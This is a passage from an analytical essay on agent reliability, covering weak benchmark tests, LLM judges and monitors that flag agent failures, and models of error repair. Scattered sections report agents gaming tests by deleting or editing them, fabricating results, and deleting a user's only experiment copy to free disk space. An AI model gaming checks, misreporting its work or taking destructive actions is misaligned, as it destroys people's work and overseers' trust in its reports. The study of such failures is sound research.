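These percentages are shares of the patches that passed, whereas f is a share of the patches that were wrong. The 30 agents made 15,000 attempts, and 3,959 failed the original tests. If all of those were wrong, f is 2,184/(2,184 + 3,959), or about 0.36. The same calculation for the other audits gives very different results:

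| Added tests | Patches examined | Wrong among passing | Estimated f |
|---|---|---|---|
| *UTBoost* | 11,041 from 30 agents | 1% | 0.03 |
| Wang, Pradel and Liu | Passing patches from three agents | 11% | 0.13 |
| *SWE-ABS* | The same 11,041 | 19.8% | 0.36 |

The first and last rows cover the same patches and original tests, so the twelvefold difference comes entirely from the added tests. As with defective processors, a thorough search finds errors that an earlier one missed, and the true f could be even higher.

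Some of the rejected patches may have been correct. *SWE-ABS* reports correcting added tests that were too specific to the human solution in 53 tasks. Leaving out all rejections in those tasks would lower f to about 0.30. Whether a patch is wrong can also be debatable. In one task, 25 patches gave another program a database password without first converting it to text, which fails if the password is an integer. The paper's summary of the request does not mention integer passwords.

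Developers judge a patch by more than whether it passes the tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches by AI agents, without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. METR adjusted this figure for inconsistent reviewing, because the maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human patches that the projects had already adopted.

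Some rejections concerned style or readability, and the agents had no chance to respond to comments as a human developer would, so half is not an estimate of how many passing patches were wrong. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current agents may do better.

### Correct programs that fail

Tests can also raise false alarms. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8%, they checked for features the request did not mention. One suite imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name not given in the request, so a correct solution that used another name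 failed.

The 59.4% applies to tasks chosen because a strong model often failed them. If the other 362 tasks were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed. METR found a much lower rate. The maintainers in its study reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found an acceptable patch for only one issue. But they also rejected many patches that had passed, so they may have rejected some correct patches because of their style.

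False alarms do more than waste attempts. If a correct program fails with probability g, the chance that a passing program is correct becomes

p(1 − g)/(p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f)

When an attempt is correct with probability p = 0.3 and a wrong program passes the tests with probability f = 0.1, an accepted program has a 0.81 chance of being correct. That chance falls to 0.68 if the tests also reject half of the correct programs, because the agent then tries again and may produce a wrong program that passes. If f were zero, these false alarms would only delay the agent.

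They also make f harder to estimate. If half of the 3,959 failed patches in the *SWE-ABS* sample were correct, there would be fewer wrong patches in total, and f would be 0.52 instead of 0.36.

OpenAI initially recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Weak tests were the main problem in 4.1% of tasks according to an AI-assisted review, and in 9.4% according to human engineers. In a sample of 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, however, the *SWE-ABS* tests cut agents' scores by 16 percentage points on average. OpenAI closely examined only the 286 tasks an automated filter had flagged, so it could have missed weak tests in the rest. The *SWE-ABS* sample included only tasks that at least one agent had passed, which are the only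 tasks where a wrong patch could have been accepted.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, any hidden requirements in its tests, and a second score on a cleaner set of tasks.

### Testing after each edit or at the end

Running a suite more often shortens the detection latency but does not make the suite stronger. The shorter latency can outweigh a large gap in strength. Suppose an open error has a 5% chance of becoming permanent at each step, as in the earlier examples. A perfect suite that runs every 40 steps catches 43% of errors in time, while a suite that misses 36% of errors but runs every five steps catches 57%.

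This comparison assumes that the tests give useful results on unfinished work. Tests for existing features usually do, and an agent can run them after every edit. But a test for a new feature will fail until the agent has built that feature, so an early failure is little evidence of whether the work so far is correct. Some errors will therefore remain undetected until late in the run, however often the agent tests.

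Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, recorded when six models wrote new test files on SWE-bench Verified. When agents wrote such files, they wrote the first one on average 41% of the way through solved runs and 37% of the way through unsolved runs. They wrote the last one at 78% and 80%, respectively. They also ran these files more often in unsolved runs (6.5 times) than in solved runs (4.8 times).

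The study did not vary when agents tested, and an agent struggling with a hard task has more reason to test, so the results do not show that early or frequent testing is harmful. To measure the effect of latency, an experiment would have to give agents the same suite on the same tasks and change only how often it runs.

### Tests that repeat the agent's mistake

When an agent writes its own tests, it also decides what the correct answers are. If the shop's discount starts at $100 but the agent believes that it applies only above $100, the agent may write a test that expects no discount on an order of exactly $100. A program with the same error then passes the test. Two redundant computers can likewise fail together from a shared cause.

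Suppose 30% of wrong programs result from a misread request, and the agent's tests repeat every misreading but catch 90% of other errors. Then f is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.37. If the tests caught 99% of the other errors, f would still be 0.31. A few tests from someone who understood the request could therefore lower f much more than additional tests from the same agent.

Agents' test files suggest that this risk is real. Chen and colleagues found that 52–60% of the automatic checks, depending on the model, tested for an exact value, which the agent had to choose. All five models that regularly wrote test files used far more print statements than automatic checks. In the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 print statements and five checks. A printed value reveals an error only if the agent recognises that the value is wrong, which the agent won't do if it has misunderstood the request.

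Many tests written by language models are wrong. *REAgent* (2026) checked such tests against the human solutions in three benchmarks. A set of tests counted as correct if it reproduced the original bug, passed with the human solution in place, and did not break on existing features. When the models wrote tests without further guidance, 13% were correct. The paper's method, which refines the tests over several rounds, raised this to 23–46%. These figures do not separate misreadings of the request from ordinary coding mistakes, so they cannot show how often an agent's program and tests share an error. *REAgent* also reports that imperfect tests can still improve the final patches.

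Chen and colleagues tried changing how often agents wrote tests. They asked two models to write new test files and two others not to, then compared the results with earlier runs on the same 500 tasks:

| Model | Instruction | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Do not write tests | 317 | 304 |
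| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Do not write tests | 300 | 291 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. GPT-5.2's result is the most informative because the model had written test files in only 2.4% of tasks before and started writing them in another 93%. It solved 27 tasks it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved, which could easily be chance variation between runs. The two models that stopped writing tests may have become slightly worse. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, and its input fell by 49%.

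New test files therefore seem to add little in this setting. Shared misunderstandings could explain this, but so could the agents' freedom to run the project's existing tests or try out code directly. The benchmark's own tests also determined which tasks counted as solved, so the table would omit any improvement those tests cannot detect.

### Passing without solving the task

An agent that can see the tests can make them pass without fixing the program. It can delete a failing test, change the expected answer, or add a special case that returns the right answer only for the tested input. If a tenth of wrong programs contain special cases for every visible test, adding more visible tests cannot bring f below 0.1. Hidden tests, which the agent cannot edit, can catch these programs by using different inputs.

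There is little evidence on how often coding agents tamper with tests. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* reports that some agents fabricated results in runs that scored as solved, and Zhao and colleagues found fabricated evidence in failed terminal runs, but neither finding gives the rate of test tampering. Stroebl and colleagues warn that training could make the problem worse, because a model that learns from weak tests may learn to exploit them.

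Most wrong patches that pass SWE-bench look like ordinary mistakes. *SWE-ABS* classified 100 of them and found that 47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete, for example because they ignored an unusual input. Only 14 had simpler errors, such as a wrong data type. The original tests may have removed most of the simple errors, since every patch in the sample had already passed them. *SWE-ABS* instead takes the results as a sign that models have largely mastered the simpler aspects of coding.

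Hidden tests lose some of their value if the solution was in the model's training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that was not specified in the request. The model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software.

Even strong hidden tests check only the finished program, not what the agent did to produce it. In one run from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find. That directory held the only copy of a weeks-long experiment, but the run still counted as solved.

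## Detector tests: how well models spot an agent's mistake

Many agent tasks have no test suite, so the usual alternative is to have a language model read the agent's trajectory. The model can judge after the run whether the agent failed, find the step where the agent went wrong, or raise an alarm while repair is still possible. Only an alarm during the run can shorten detection latency. A verdict afterwards can still help choose between attempts, and knowing the faulty step can help with repair.

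### Judging a finished run

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* tested six models as judges on TRAVERSE, its collection of annotated runs. The paper gives each judge's recall and its precision, which is the share of flagged runs that had really failed. Together these imply how often the judge flagged a correct run:

| Judge | Failed software runs flagged | Correct software runs flagged | Failed terminal runs flagged | Correct terminal runs flagged |
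|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 55% | 98% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 48% | 97% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 17% | 92% | 51% |

GPT-5.5 caught most failures but also flagged more than half of the correct runs. Claude Opus 4.6 raised fewer false alarms but missed two-thirds of the software failures.

On software and terminal tasks, the best judges scored only two points higher than a judge that flagged every run as failed. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 70% for software and 88% for terminal tasks. Flagging every run would have scored 68% and 86%, because 51% of the software runs and 75% of the terminal runs had failed. The paper concludes from the judges' scores that detecting a failure is much easier than locating it. The judges showed more skill on science tasks, where runs average only about ten steps and GPT-5.5 scored 80%, compared with 54%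 for flagging every run.

### Finding the step where it went wrong

On the failed TRAVERSE runs, the best judge for software tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro, picked the exact step of the first mistake 26.8% of the time. The best judge for terminal tasks, GPT-5.5, did so 32.3% of the time. GPT-5.5 came within three steps in about half of the runs of each kind. Doubtful labels may explain some of the misses, since the success rate of restarted agents often didn't drop at a step marked as the first mistake. But the human annotators agreed fairly well, so the labels probably don't explain most of the misses.

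*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tested models on runs with a planted error, so the error's location was known. GPT-4.1 found the correct step in 58.8% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2%. Their wrong answers usually came after the error, by a median of eight steps. An agent that returned to one of these later steps would keep the original mistake.

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on labelling steps as correct, neutral or wrong, using 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs that people had already labelled. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but identified the first error in only 65.8% of runs. The 65.8% figure is more generous than the TRAVERSE one because it includes runs without errors, which count as correct if the model flags nothing.

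The four sets of tasks in AgentProcessBench differ in length. The best judge's accuracy on first errors fell from 70% in runs averaging about four steps to 64% in runs averaging about 14. The small model Qwen3-4B fell from 59% to 38%, but it did even worse, at 29%, on the two sets of intermediate length. The type of task therefore seems to matter at least as much as length in runs averaging up to about 14 steps. TRAVERSE's judges did far worse on software and terminal runs, which average about 30 steps, than on the short science runs, but those tasks also differ in other ways.

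Fan and colleagues also found that models too often labeled steps correct, especially neutral ones. A failed search may be a sensible attempt or a waste of time, and often only later steps show which.

Newer models still often fail at this. *Fine-MFA* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 270 failed runs by desktop agents and simulated robots. The best score for locating the source of the failure was 41 out of 100, with partial credit for near misses. GPT-5.6 Sol's accounts of how an error spread were usually consistent with the record, but they rarely matched the sequence of events the annotators identified. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that a judge has found the right step.

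Shen and colleagues found more encouraging examples when they compared judges on four failed software runs. They had measured the chance of success in these runs by restarting the agent. In three of the four, two GPT-6 judges marked a step at or before the point where the run was lost. GPT-5.5 marked a later step each time, such as the step where the agent applied a fix based on a wrong diagnosis it had made 11 steps earlier. Four illustrative runs can't give an accuracy rate, but they suggest newer judges may be better at tracing a bad action back to the reasoning behind it.

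Agents can fail to fix a mistake even after receiving a correct diagnosis. In *Fine-MFA*, agents resumed just before the faulty decision with such a diagnosis, and the best agent completed 38% of the tasks. One agent received a diagnosis that it had picked up a plate instead of a plum, but it moved the plate anyway. Every agent received some diagnosis, so the experiment does not measure how much having one helped.

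### Raising the alarm in time

Zhao and colleagues tested an alarm on their annotated Terminal-Bench runs. They cut 300 failed and 300 successful runs at various points, which gave 2,659 partial runs. They gave each one to Claude Sonnet 4.6 without revealing the outcome and asked whether the run had already passed lock-in.

When the monitor raised an alarm, it was correct 82% of the time. But it detected only 18.2% of the locked-in runs when given just the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the task's main requirements. The median lead time was zero, so a typical alarm came at lock-in rather than before it. Depending on the version, the monitor flagged only 3.7–8.7% of failures before lock-in. Even if every early alarm had led to a successful repair, permanent errors would have fallen by less than 9%. In the earlier models, that would lengthen a run's half-life by only about a tenth.

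The design of the test partly explains the lack of early warnings. The monitor had to classify whether lock-in had already happened, so any earlier alarm was technically a wrong answer. A monitor that flagged any unrepaired error might give more warning, though probably with more false alarms. There was also little time for a warning, since the median fix window in these runs was one step.

The requirements mattered most for errors that look normal without them:

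| Cause of the failure | Recall with task name only | Recall with requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored requirement | 3% | 22% |
| False assumption | 15% | 32% |
| Lack of knowledge or skill | 12% | 30% |
| Problem in the environment | 38% | 42% |

Any reader can see the error message that a missing program produces, but only a reader who knows which format the user wanted can tell that a file was saved in the wrong one. Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from failed multi-agent runs. They favour settling the task's requirements at the start, rechecking the agent's beliefs against the environment, and having something read the evidence that the agent ignored.

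A monitor could also try to predict failure before any clear mistake. Researchers often measure such predictions by AUC, the probability that the monitor rates a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one. Guessing gives 0.5. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that GLM-5.1, reading web-research runs by GLM-4.7, reached 0.68 halfway through, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own stated confidence. By the end of the run, stated confidence was the better predictor, at 0.93 compared with 0.81 for GLM-5.1.

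A monitor can score an AUC above 0.5 by recognising hard tasks rather than mistakes. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) tested for this using 147,002 runs by coding agents. The monitors could predict which tasks were likely to fail, but when attempts at the same task were compared, the AUC from early steps was about 0.50, no better than chance at identifying which attempts had gone wrong.

*StopLoss* (2026) trained a small monitor to save money by abandoning coding runs that were likely to fail. The monitor kept 99% of the successful runs on SWE-bench Verified and cut the cost per solved task by 4.5%. On the more expensive SWE-bench Pro tasks, it saved up to 31%, or 48% with a different underlying model. These savings do not increase coverage, because ending a run early does not repair the error.

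### Why most alarms can be false

The 82% precision of the Terminal-Bench monitor comes from a sample in which half of the runs had failed. Precision falls when errors are rarer. Suppose a monitor checks every step of an agent that makes an error in 3% of steps. It catches 30% of the errors and raises a false alarm on 3% of the correct steps, rates close to those of the Terminal-Bench monitor on partial runs. In 10,000 steps, it catches 90 of the 300 errors and flags 291 of the 9,700 correct steps, so only 90 of its 381 alarms, or about 24%, are real.

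| False alarms on correct steps | 30% recall | 60% recall | 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 24% | 38% | 48% |
| 1% | 48% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 95% | 97% |

The table gives the share of alarms that are real. Raising recall from 30% to 90% improves this share as much as cutting the false-alarm rate from 3% to 1%. Even if a monitor catches 90% of errors, most of its alarms are false if it also flags 3% of correct steps.

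False alarms also accumulate over a run. If they are independent, an error-free run has a 60% chance of at least one false alarm over 30 steps and a 95% chance over 100 steps. In practice, a monitor may repeat the same false alarm, which would leave more runs without any. Checking less often would reduce false alarms but increase detection latency.

Some alarms about real errors are also unnecessary, because the agent would have fixed the error itself. In *When to Intervene?*, agents recovered on their own from about 55% of their errors in desktop tasks. If the monitor caught those errors as often as the others, only about 11% of its alarms would be for errors the agent would not have fixed.

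### Waiting or stepping in

*When to Intervene?* introduces ReCoF, a method that predicts whether an agent will recover from an error without help. It uses the task's goal and up to five steps ending at the error. Classifiers trained on past errors look for patterns in the text and screenshots, and a language model estimates how hard the error will be to fix. ReCoF then combines their predictions.

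The test set had 238 errors by three models, and the published percentages imply that agents failed to recover from 94 of them. ReCoF correctly identified about 65 of these and missed about 29. It also wrongly predicted that about 30 of the other 144 would need help. Intervening after every error would have meant 144 unnecessary interventions. Intervening only when ReCoF predicted a need would avoid almost 80% of those, but it would also miss nearly a third of the errors that agents didn't recover from.

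These results assume that something has already detected the error at the step where it occurred, which the monitors above rarely do. The researchers also carried out no interventions, so the results do not show whether following ReCoF's advice would help agents finish more tasks.

A missed error may still get attention later, because the system can wait and predict again. Waiting is attractive in desktop tasks, where the median recovery took two steps, but it is riskier if errors lock in quickly. In the Terminal-Bench failures, 17% of decisive errors locked in after one or two steps, so always waiting two steps would have been too late to prevent most of those.

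### What a needless interruption costs

Interrupting an agent can make it fail a run that would otherwise have succeeded. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict failure and let it intervene up to three times in a run of at most 15 actions, by undoing the agent's latest action or adding a warning. The model had an AUC of 0.94 on held-out tasks, but on a question-answering benchmark its interventions cut the success rate of the agent MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to between 35% and 39%. GLM-4.7's success rate at best stayed the same, and Qwen3-8B's fell by at least two percentage points.

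Let p be the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those that intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it spoils. The success rate changes by

pr − (1 − p)d

so intervention helps only if p is above d/(r + d). In a pilot with Qwen3-8B on simulated household tasks, r was 12% and d was 56%, which puts the threshold at 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the formula predicted a small gain. In the full test, success rose from 5.8% to as much as 8.6%.

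The same reasoning applies to a single alarm. If only 24% of alarms are real, responding to them helps only if the chance of rescuing a failing run is more than 3.2 times the chance of spoiling a good one. In the household pilot, the chance of spoiling a good run was almost five times the chance of rescuing a failing one.

On the question-answering tasks, Qwen3-8B succeeded 57% of the time without interventions, 51% when the trained predictor triggered them, and 49% when they came at random moments at the same rate. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even perfect prediction would have added only four to eight percentage points across the three agents.

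These interventions were crude because the standard warning did not explain what was wrong. Nearly all the harm on the question-answering tasks came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent would otherwise have succeeded immediately. Allowing interventions only after step 5 brought Qwen3-8B's success rate back up to 53%. A late, specific warning to a stronger agent might therefore do much less harm.

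In *The Cost of Failure* (2026), adding one failed action and its error message to an agent's history lowered its success rate by 4.3–4.7 percentage points, although the environment had not changed. Neutral messages of the same length also lowered the success rate, but by less.

### Choosing among finished runs

A judge can compare several completed attempts and choose the best instead of interrupting the agent. In the question-answering experiment, always choosing the better of two attempts would have raised success by 7 to 11 percentage points, a larger gain for every agent than perfect intervention would have given.

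*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* trained a small model called Scout for this kind of judgement. Scout has four billion parameters and learned from 1,904 annotated runs. Part of its reward in training was the share of correct steps it recognised multiplied by the share of wrong steps it recognised, so it gained nothing from that part by calling every step in a failed run correct. The paper reports that Scout locates first mistakes better than the much larger judges, and compares the judges' choices among the same attempts:

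| Benchmark | Single attempt | Gemini 3.1 Pro chooses | Scout chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 81.8% | 84.3% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.6% | 75.8% | 78.0% |

The single-attempt figures are for Claude Opus 4.6. On BixBench, a set of biology tasks that Scout had not seen in training, Scout's choices raised success from 50.1% to 53.2%. The large gain on Terminal-Bench was measured on only 89 tasks, and most of Scout's training runs came from terminal work, so the smaller gains probably better indicate how much Scout would help on unfamiliar tasks.

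Choosing among several runs requires only a ranking of whole runs, but judging individual steps can improve the choice. Fan and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 with extended reasoning choose among eight attempts at general-assistant tasks. It picked a correct answer 56.6% of the time when it used only its verdicts on the outcomes, and 64.2% when it also used its labels for the steps. Picking a correct attempt whenever there was one would have scored 77.4%.

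The agent has to complete each task several times, which multiplies the computation required. The method also works only if the attempts can run in separate copies of the environment, so an agent that emails a client can't make eight attempts and keep the best one.

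## Where the models and the measurements agree and clash

The reliability models require as inputs how often errors arise, how quickly the system repairs them, and how both rates change over time. Studies of agents report numbers that look like these inputs, but some of these numbers measure something else.

### Correct steps on top of an old error

The simplest way to fit a Markov chain to the annotated runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* is to assume that an agent is in error whenever its latest step is wrong. With the step-error rates given earlier, an error in a software run would last about 1.7 steps, and late in a run the agent would be free of error about 95% of the time. The outcomes do not fit this picture:

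| | Software runs | Terminal runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a wrong stretch | 1.7 steps | 2.4 steps |
| Predicted to be free of error late in the run | 95% | 89% |
| Solved the task after a first mistake | 72% | 19% |
| Repair chance per step, from the step labels | 60% | 42% |
| Repair chance per step, from the outcomes | About 9% | Under 1% |

The last row is a rough calculation. It assumes that about 14 steps remain after the first mistake in a software run and 26 in a terminal run, and that a run fails only if this mistake is still unrepaired at the end. Later mistakes cause some of the failures, so the true repair rates are probably higher. But the gap in terminal runs is so large that later mistakes probably don't explain all of it.

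The definition of a wrong step explains much of the gap. Annotators marked a step as wrong only if it committed the agent to something, was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and led away from any remaining solution. Under this rule, reading a file cannot be wrong, and neither can a sensible action based on a false belief that the agent has no reason to doubt. A run can therefore get one wrong label followed by twenty correct ones, which is how 84% of failed software and terminal runs could end on a correct step.

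A language-model judge also sorted the mistakes into new ones and consequences of earlier ones. The share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third, which suggests that old errors were still active. However, the judge has more earlier mistakes to blame for a late one, so the share might fall somewhat anyway.

In the failed desktop runs that Hu and colleagues studied, errors stayed hidden for a median of 17 steps, and 60% surfaced only at the final step. *When to Intervene?* found that agents typically recognised an error after about one step. The two results are compatible because the first covers only errors that ruined a run and the second leaves out errors that the agent never recognised, so neither gives the typical detection latency of all errors.

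A model of agents therefore needs a hidden state for whether the work is sound, and the step labels are only an unreliable sign of that state. Estimating the repair rate requires outcomes or restarted runs, not just the labels. Outcomes can also be misleading. A safety audit of the annotated runs flagged 65 unsafe actions, 75% of them irreversible, and some of the 65 were in runs scored as solved.

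### Delay or difficulty

The chance of repair can fall as errors get older simply because agents repair the easy ones first. Suppose there are 100 errors. Half are easy, with a 40% chance of repair at every step, and half are hard, with a 2% chance at every step. No error ever becomes permanent or harder to repair:

| Age of the errors | Easy errors left | Hard errors left | Chance of repair at the next step |
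|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 50 | 50 | 21% |
| 5 steps | 3.9 | 45.2 | 5.0% |
| 10 steps | 0.3 | 40.9 | 2.3% |

The average chance of repair falls by nearly 90% in ten steps, although delay does no harm. The record could be the same if all 100 errors were identical and each became harder to repair with age. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter can prevent any repair for ten steps and then let the agent try. The chance of repair at the next step is still 21% if delay does no harm, but 2.3% if errors become harder to repair with age.

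The delayed-repair experiment by Hu and colleagues comes closest to this, but only 180 of its 619 failures remained at 25 steps, the longest delay. The 439 that had dropped out could include all 48 errors that agents recovered from with no delay, but this is unlikely because execution slips, the easiest type of error, did not drop out noticeably faster than the others. Delay probably does some harm, but the published figures do not show how much.

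The only comparison of matched runs is between delays of 20 and 25 steps, where at most five recoveries disappeared. Five changes in the same direction would happen by chance about once in 32 times. The existing data may allow a better comparison. The 180 failures that remained at 25 steps were probably also tested with no delay, so reporting their recovery rate at every delay would keep the mix of errors constant.

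The same ambiguity affects advice about when an agent should give up. In the Terminal-Bench runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated, successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed ones took 12. They conclude that agents should limit the time spent on a repair. If the long repairs involved harder errors, a limit would save computation but would not by itself make more runs succeed. They also cite an analysis of 9,374 coding runs by Mehtiyev and Assunção, in which the usual link between longer runs and failure reversed after controlling for task difficulty.

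### Testing whether a Markov chain fits

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* fits and tests Markov chains with a method called TraceToChain. To check whether the next step depends on the previous state as well as the current one, the method uses the Akaike information criterion, which favours a close fit and penalises extra parameters. With five states and two possible endings, a chain that uses only the current state has 30 free probabilities, and one that also uses the previous state has 150. The criterion favours the second chain only if it raises the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by more than 120.

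The test can therefore miss weak memory in a small set of runs. The 15 simulated sets in which it detected memory were easy cases, because the more complex chain led by at least 1,310 points on the criterion and any lead above zero would have counted as detection.

The other test compares predicted and observed times to success. It uses only successful runs, so it excludes any run that fails because of a hidden error.

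Both tests can miss an error that leaves the visible steps unchanged until the run ends. Suppose an agent misreads a requirement and uses the same tools it would have used anyway, but its final answer is wrong. Knowing the previous tool call would not improve the prediction, so the simpler chain would pass, and it could also predict the overall success rate correctly. But it could not predict the effect of repairing misreadings sooner, because it has no state for them. This matters because *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proposes using fitted chains to estimate the effects of design changes, such as adding a fallback tool.

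The validation used only simulated data. For each of seven agent frameworks, the researchers generated 400 runs from a known Markov chain, added noise to the recorded features, and cut about 5% of the runs short. The small prediction errors on these runs show that the method can recover a Markov chain when there is one. The paper acknowledges that this does not establish that real agents behave like a Markov chain, and suggests semi-Markov or hidden-state models for runs that fail the tests.

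### Correlated errors and long runs

*Beyond pass@1* tested ten open models on 396 tasks that would take a person from under five minutes to over two hours. It argues that an agent that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong, and that long runs therefore fail far more often than they would if errors were independent. The persistence is plausible, but the higher failure rate does not follow from it if the error rate per step stays the same. In the earlier example with a 3% error rate per step, clustering the errors raised the share of error-free 100-step runs from about 5% to 37%.

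The paper's argument relies on variance. Correlation makes the number of errors vary more between runs, but if the average stays at three errors per run, runs with many errors have to be balanced by more runs with few or none. The paper also gives a lower bound on the probability of failure that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This bound cannot hold for long runs, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

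*Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves the equivalent result for repeated attempts. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of its tasks and 10% of the time on the rest. Its average success rate is 50%, so if attempts were independent, three attempts at the same task would all succeed 12.5% of the time. They actually all succeed 36.5% of the time, because the successes cluster on the easy tasks.

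Whether clustering helps or harms an agent depends on how many errors it can repair. With the same 3% error rate, an agent that can repair up to two errors completes about 42% of 100-step runs if errors are independent, but only 37% if they come in groups of three. If it can repair only one, clustering helps again.

The results in *Beyond pass@1* do not clearly show the faster decline either. To predict performance with independent errors, the paper squares a model's success rate on short tasks for medium tasks, and raises it to the fourth power for long ones. It then gives one example of each in which a model did worse than predicted. Applying the same rule to all ten models, and the eighth power to very long tasks, gives a different picture:

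| Task length | Average predicted success | Average observed success | Models above their prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 62% | 60% | 4 of 10 |
| Long | 46% | 51% | 8 of 10 |
| Very long | 29% | 52% | 10 of 10 |

On long and very long tasks, most models did better than predicted under the assumption that errors are independent. Clustered errors could explain this, but so could repairs or a mixture of easy and hard tasks. The predictions are also unreliable because they assume that the number of steps doubles from one category to the next. The categories are based on human working time, and some document tasks that take a person 45–60 minutes need only 4–8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15–25.

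*Beyond pass@1* cites early failures as further evidence of correlated errors. For the model GLM-4.5 Air, the share of attempts that ended before completing the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. But longer tasks may have harder first subtasks, or their longer instructions could make the agent less accurate from the start, as they seemed to in Zhao's preregistered experiments. Either would raise the error rate, which makes long runs worse whether or not errors are correlated.

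### How many failures better detection could prevent

The fix windows in the Terminal-Bench study allow a rough estimate of what faster detection could achieve. Of the 1,794 runs that Zhao and colleagues analysed, 610 succeeded, or 34%. The table adds the failures that a detector could have rescued if it needed a fix window of a given length:

| Fix window needed | Failures within reach | Success if every rescue works | Success if 37% of rescues work |
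|---|---|---|---|
| At least one step | 721 | 74% | 49% |
| At least three steps | 520 | 63% | 45% |
| More than ten steps | 239 | 47% | 39% |

The 37% is the share of runs that the three strongest models completed in the desktop experiment by Hu and colleagues when told where the error was. Those tasks were different from the terminal tasks, and the models had already failed them three times, so the right discount for terminal tasks could be larger or smaller. But unlike the third column, the 37% accounts for the need to finish the task after repairing the error.

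The figures in the third column are upper bounds, reached only if the detector flags every error within reach, the agent always repairs it before lock-in, no later mistake ruins the run, and false alarms never disrupt a successful run. The 74% figure is especially optimistic because many of those errors locked in after only one or two steps.

The monitor that Zhao and colleagues tested flagged only 3.7–8.7% of failures before lock-in. In the full set of runs, that would be 44 to 103 failures. Rescuing all of them would raise the success rate to 36–40%, and rescuing 37% would raise it to 35–36%.

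False alarms could cancel even this gain. The monitor wrongly flagged 2–3% of the early partial runs that went on to succeed. At 3% per check, five independent checks would interrupt about 86 of the 610 successful runs. If half the interruptions made the agent fail, the monitor would cause 43 failures and prevent at most 38. Half is a pessimistic assumption, though close to the 56% Vasudev and colleagues found in their household pilot. A more cautious response to alarms, such as running a test before changing anything, would cause fewer failures.

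The upper bounds assume that detection comes after an error and that lock-in occurs where the annotators placed it. A more capable agent might exceed these bounds by recovering after the annotated lock-in. A check before the action, or an agent that makes fewer mistakes, might also have prevented some of the 463 failures that locked in immediately.
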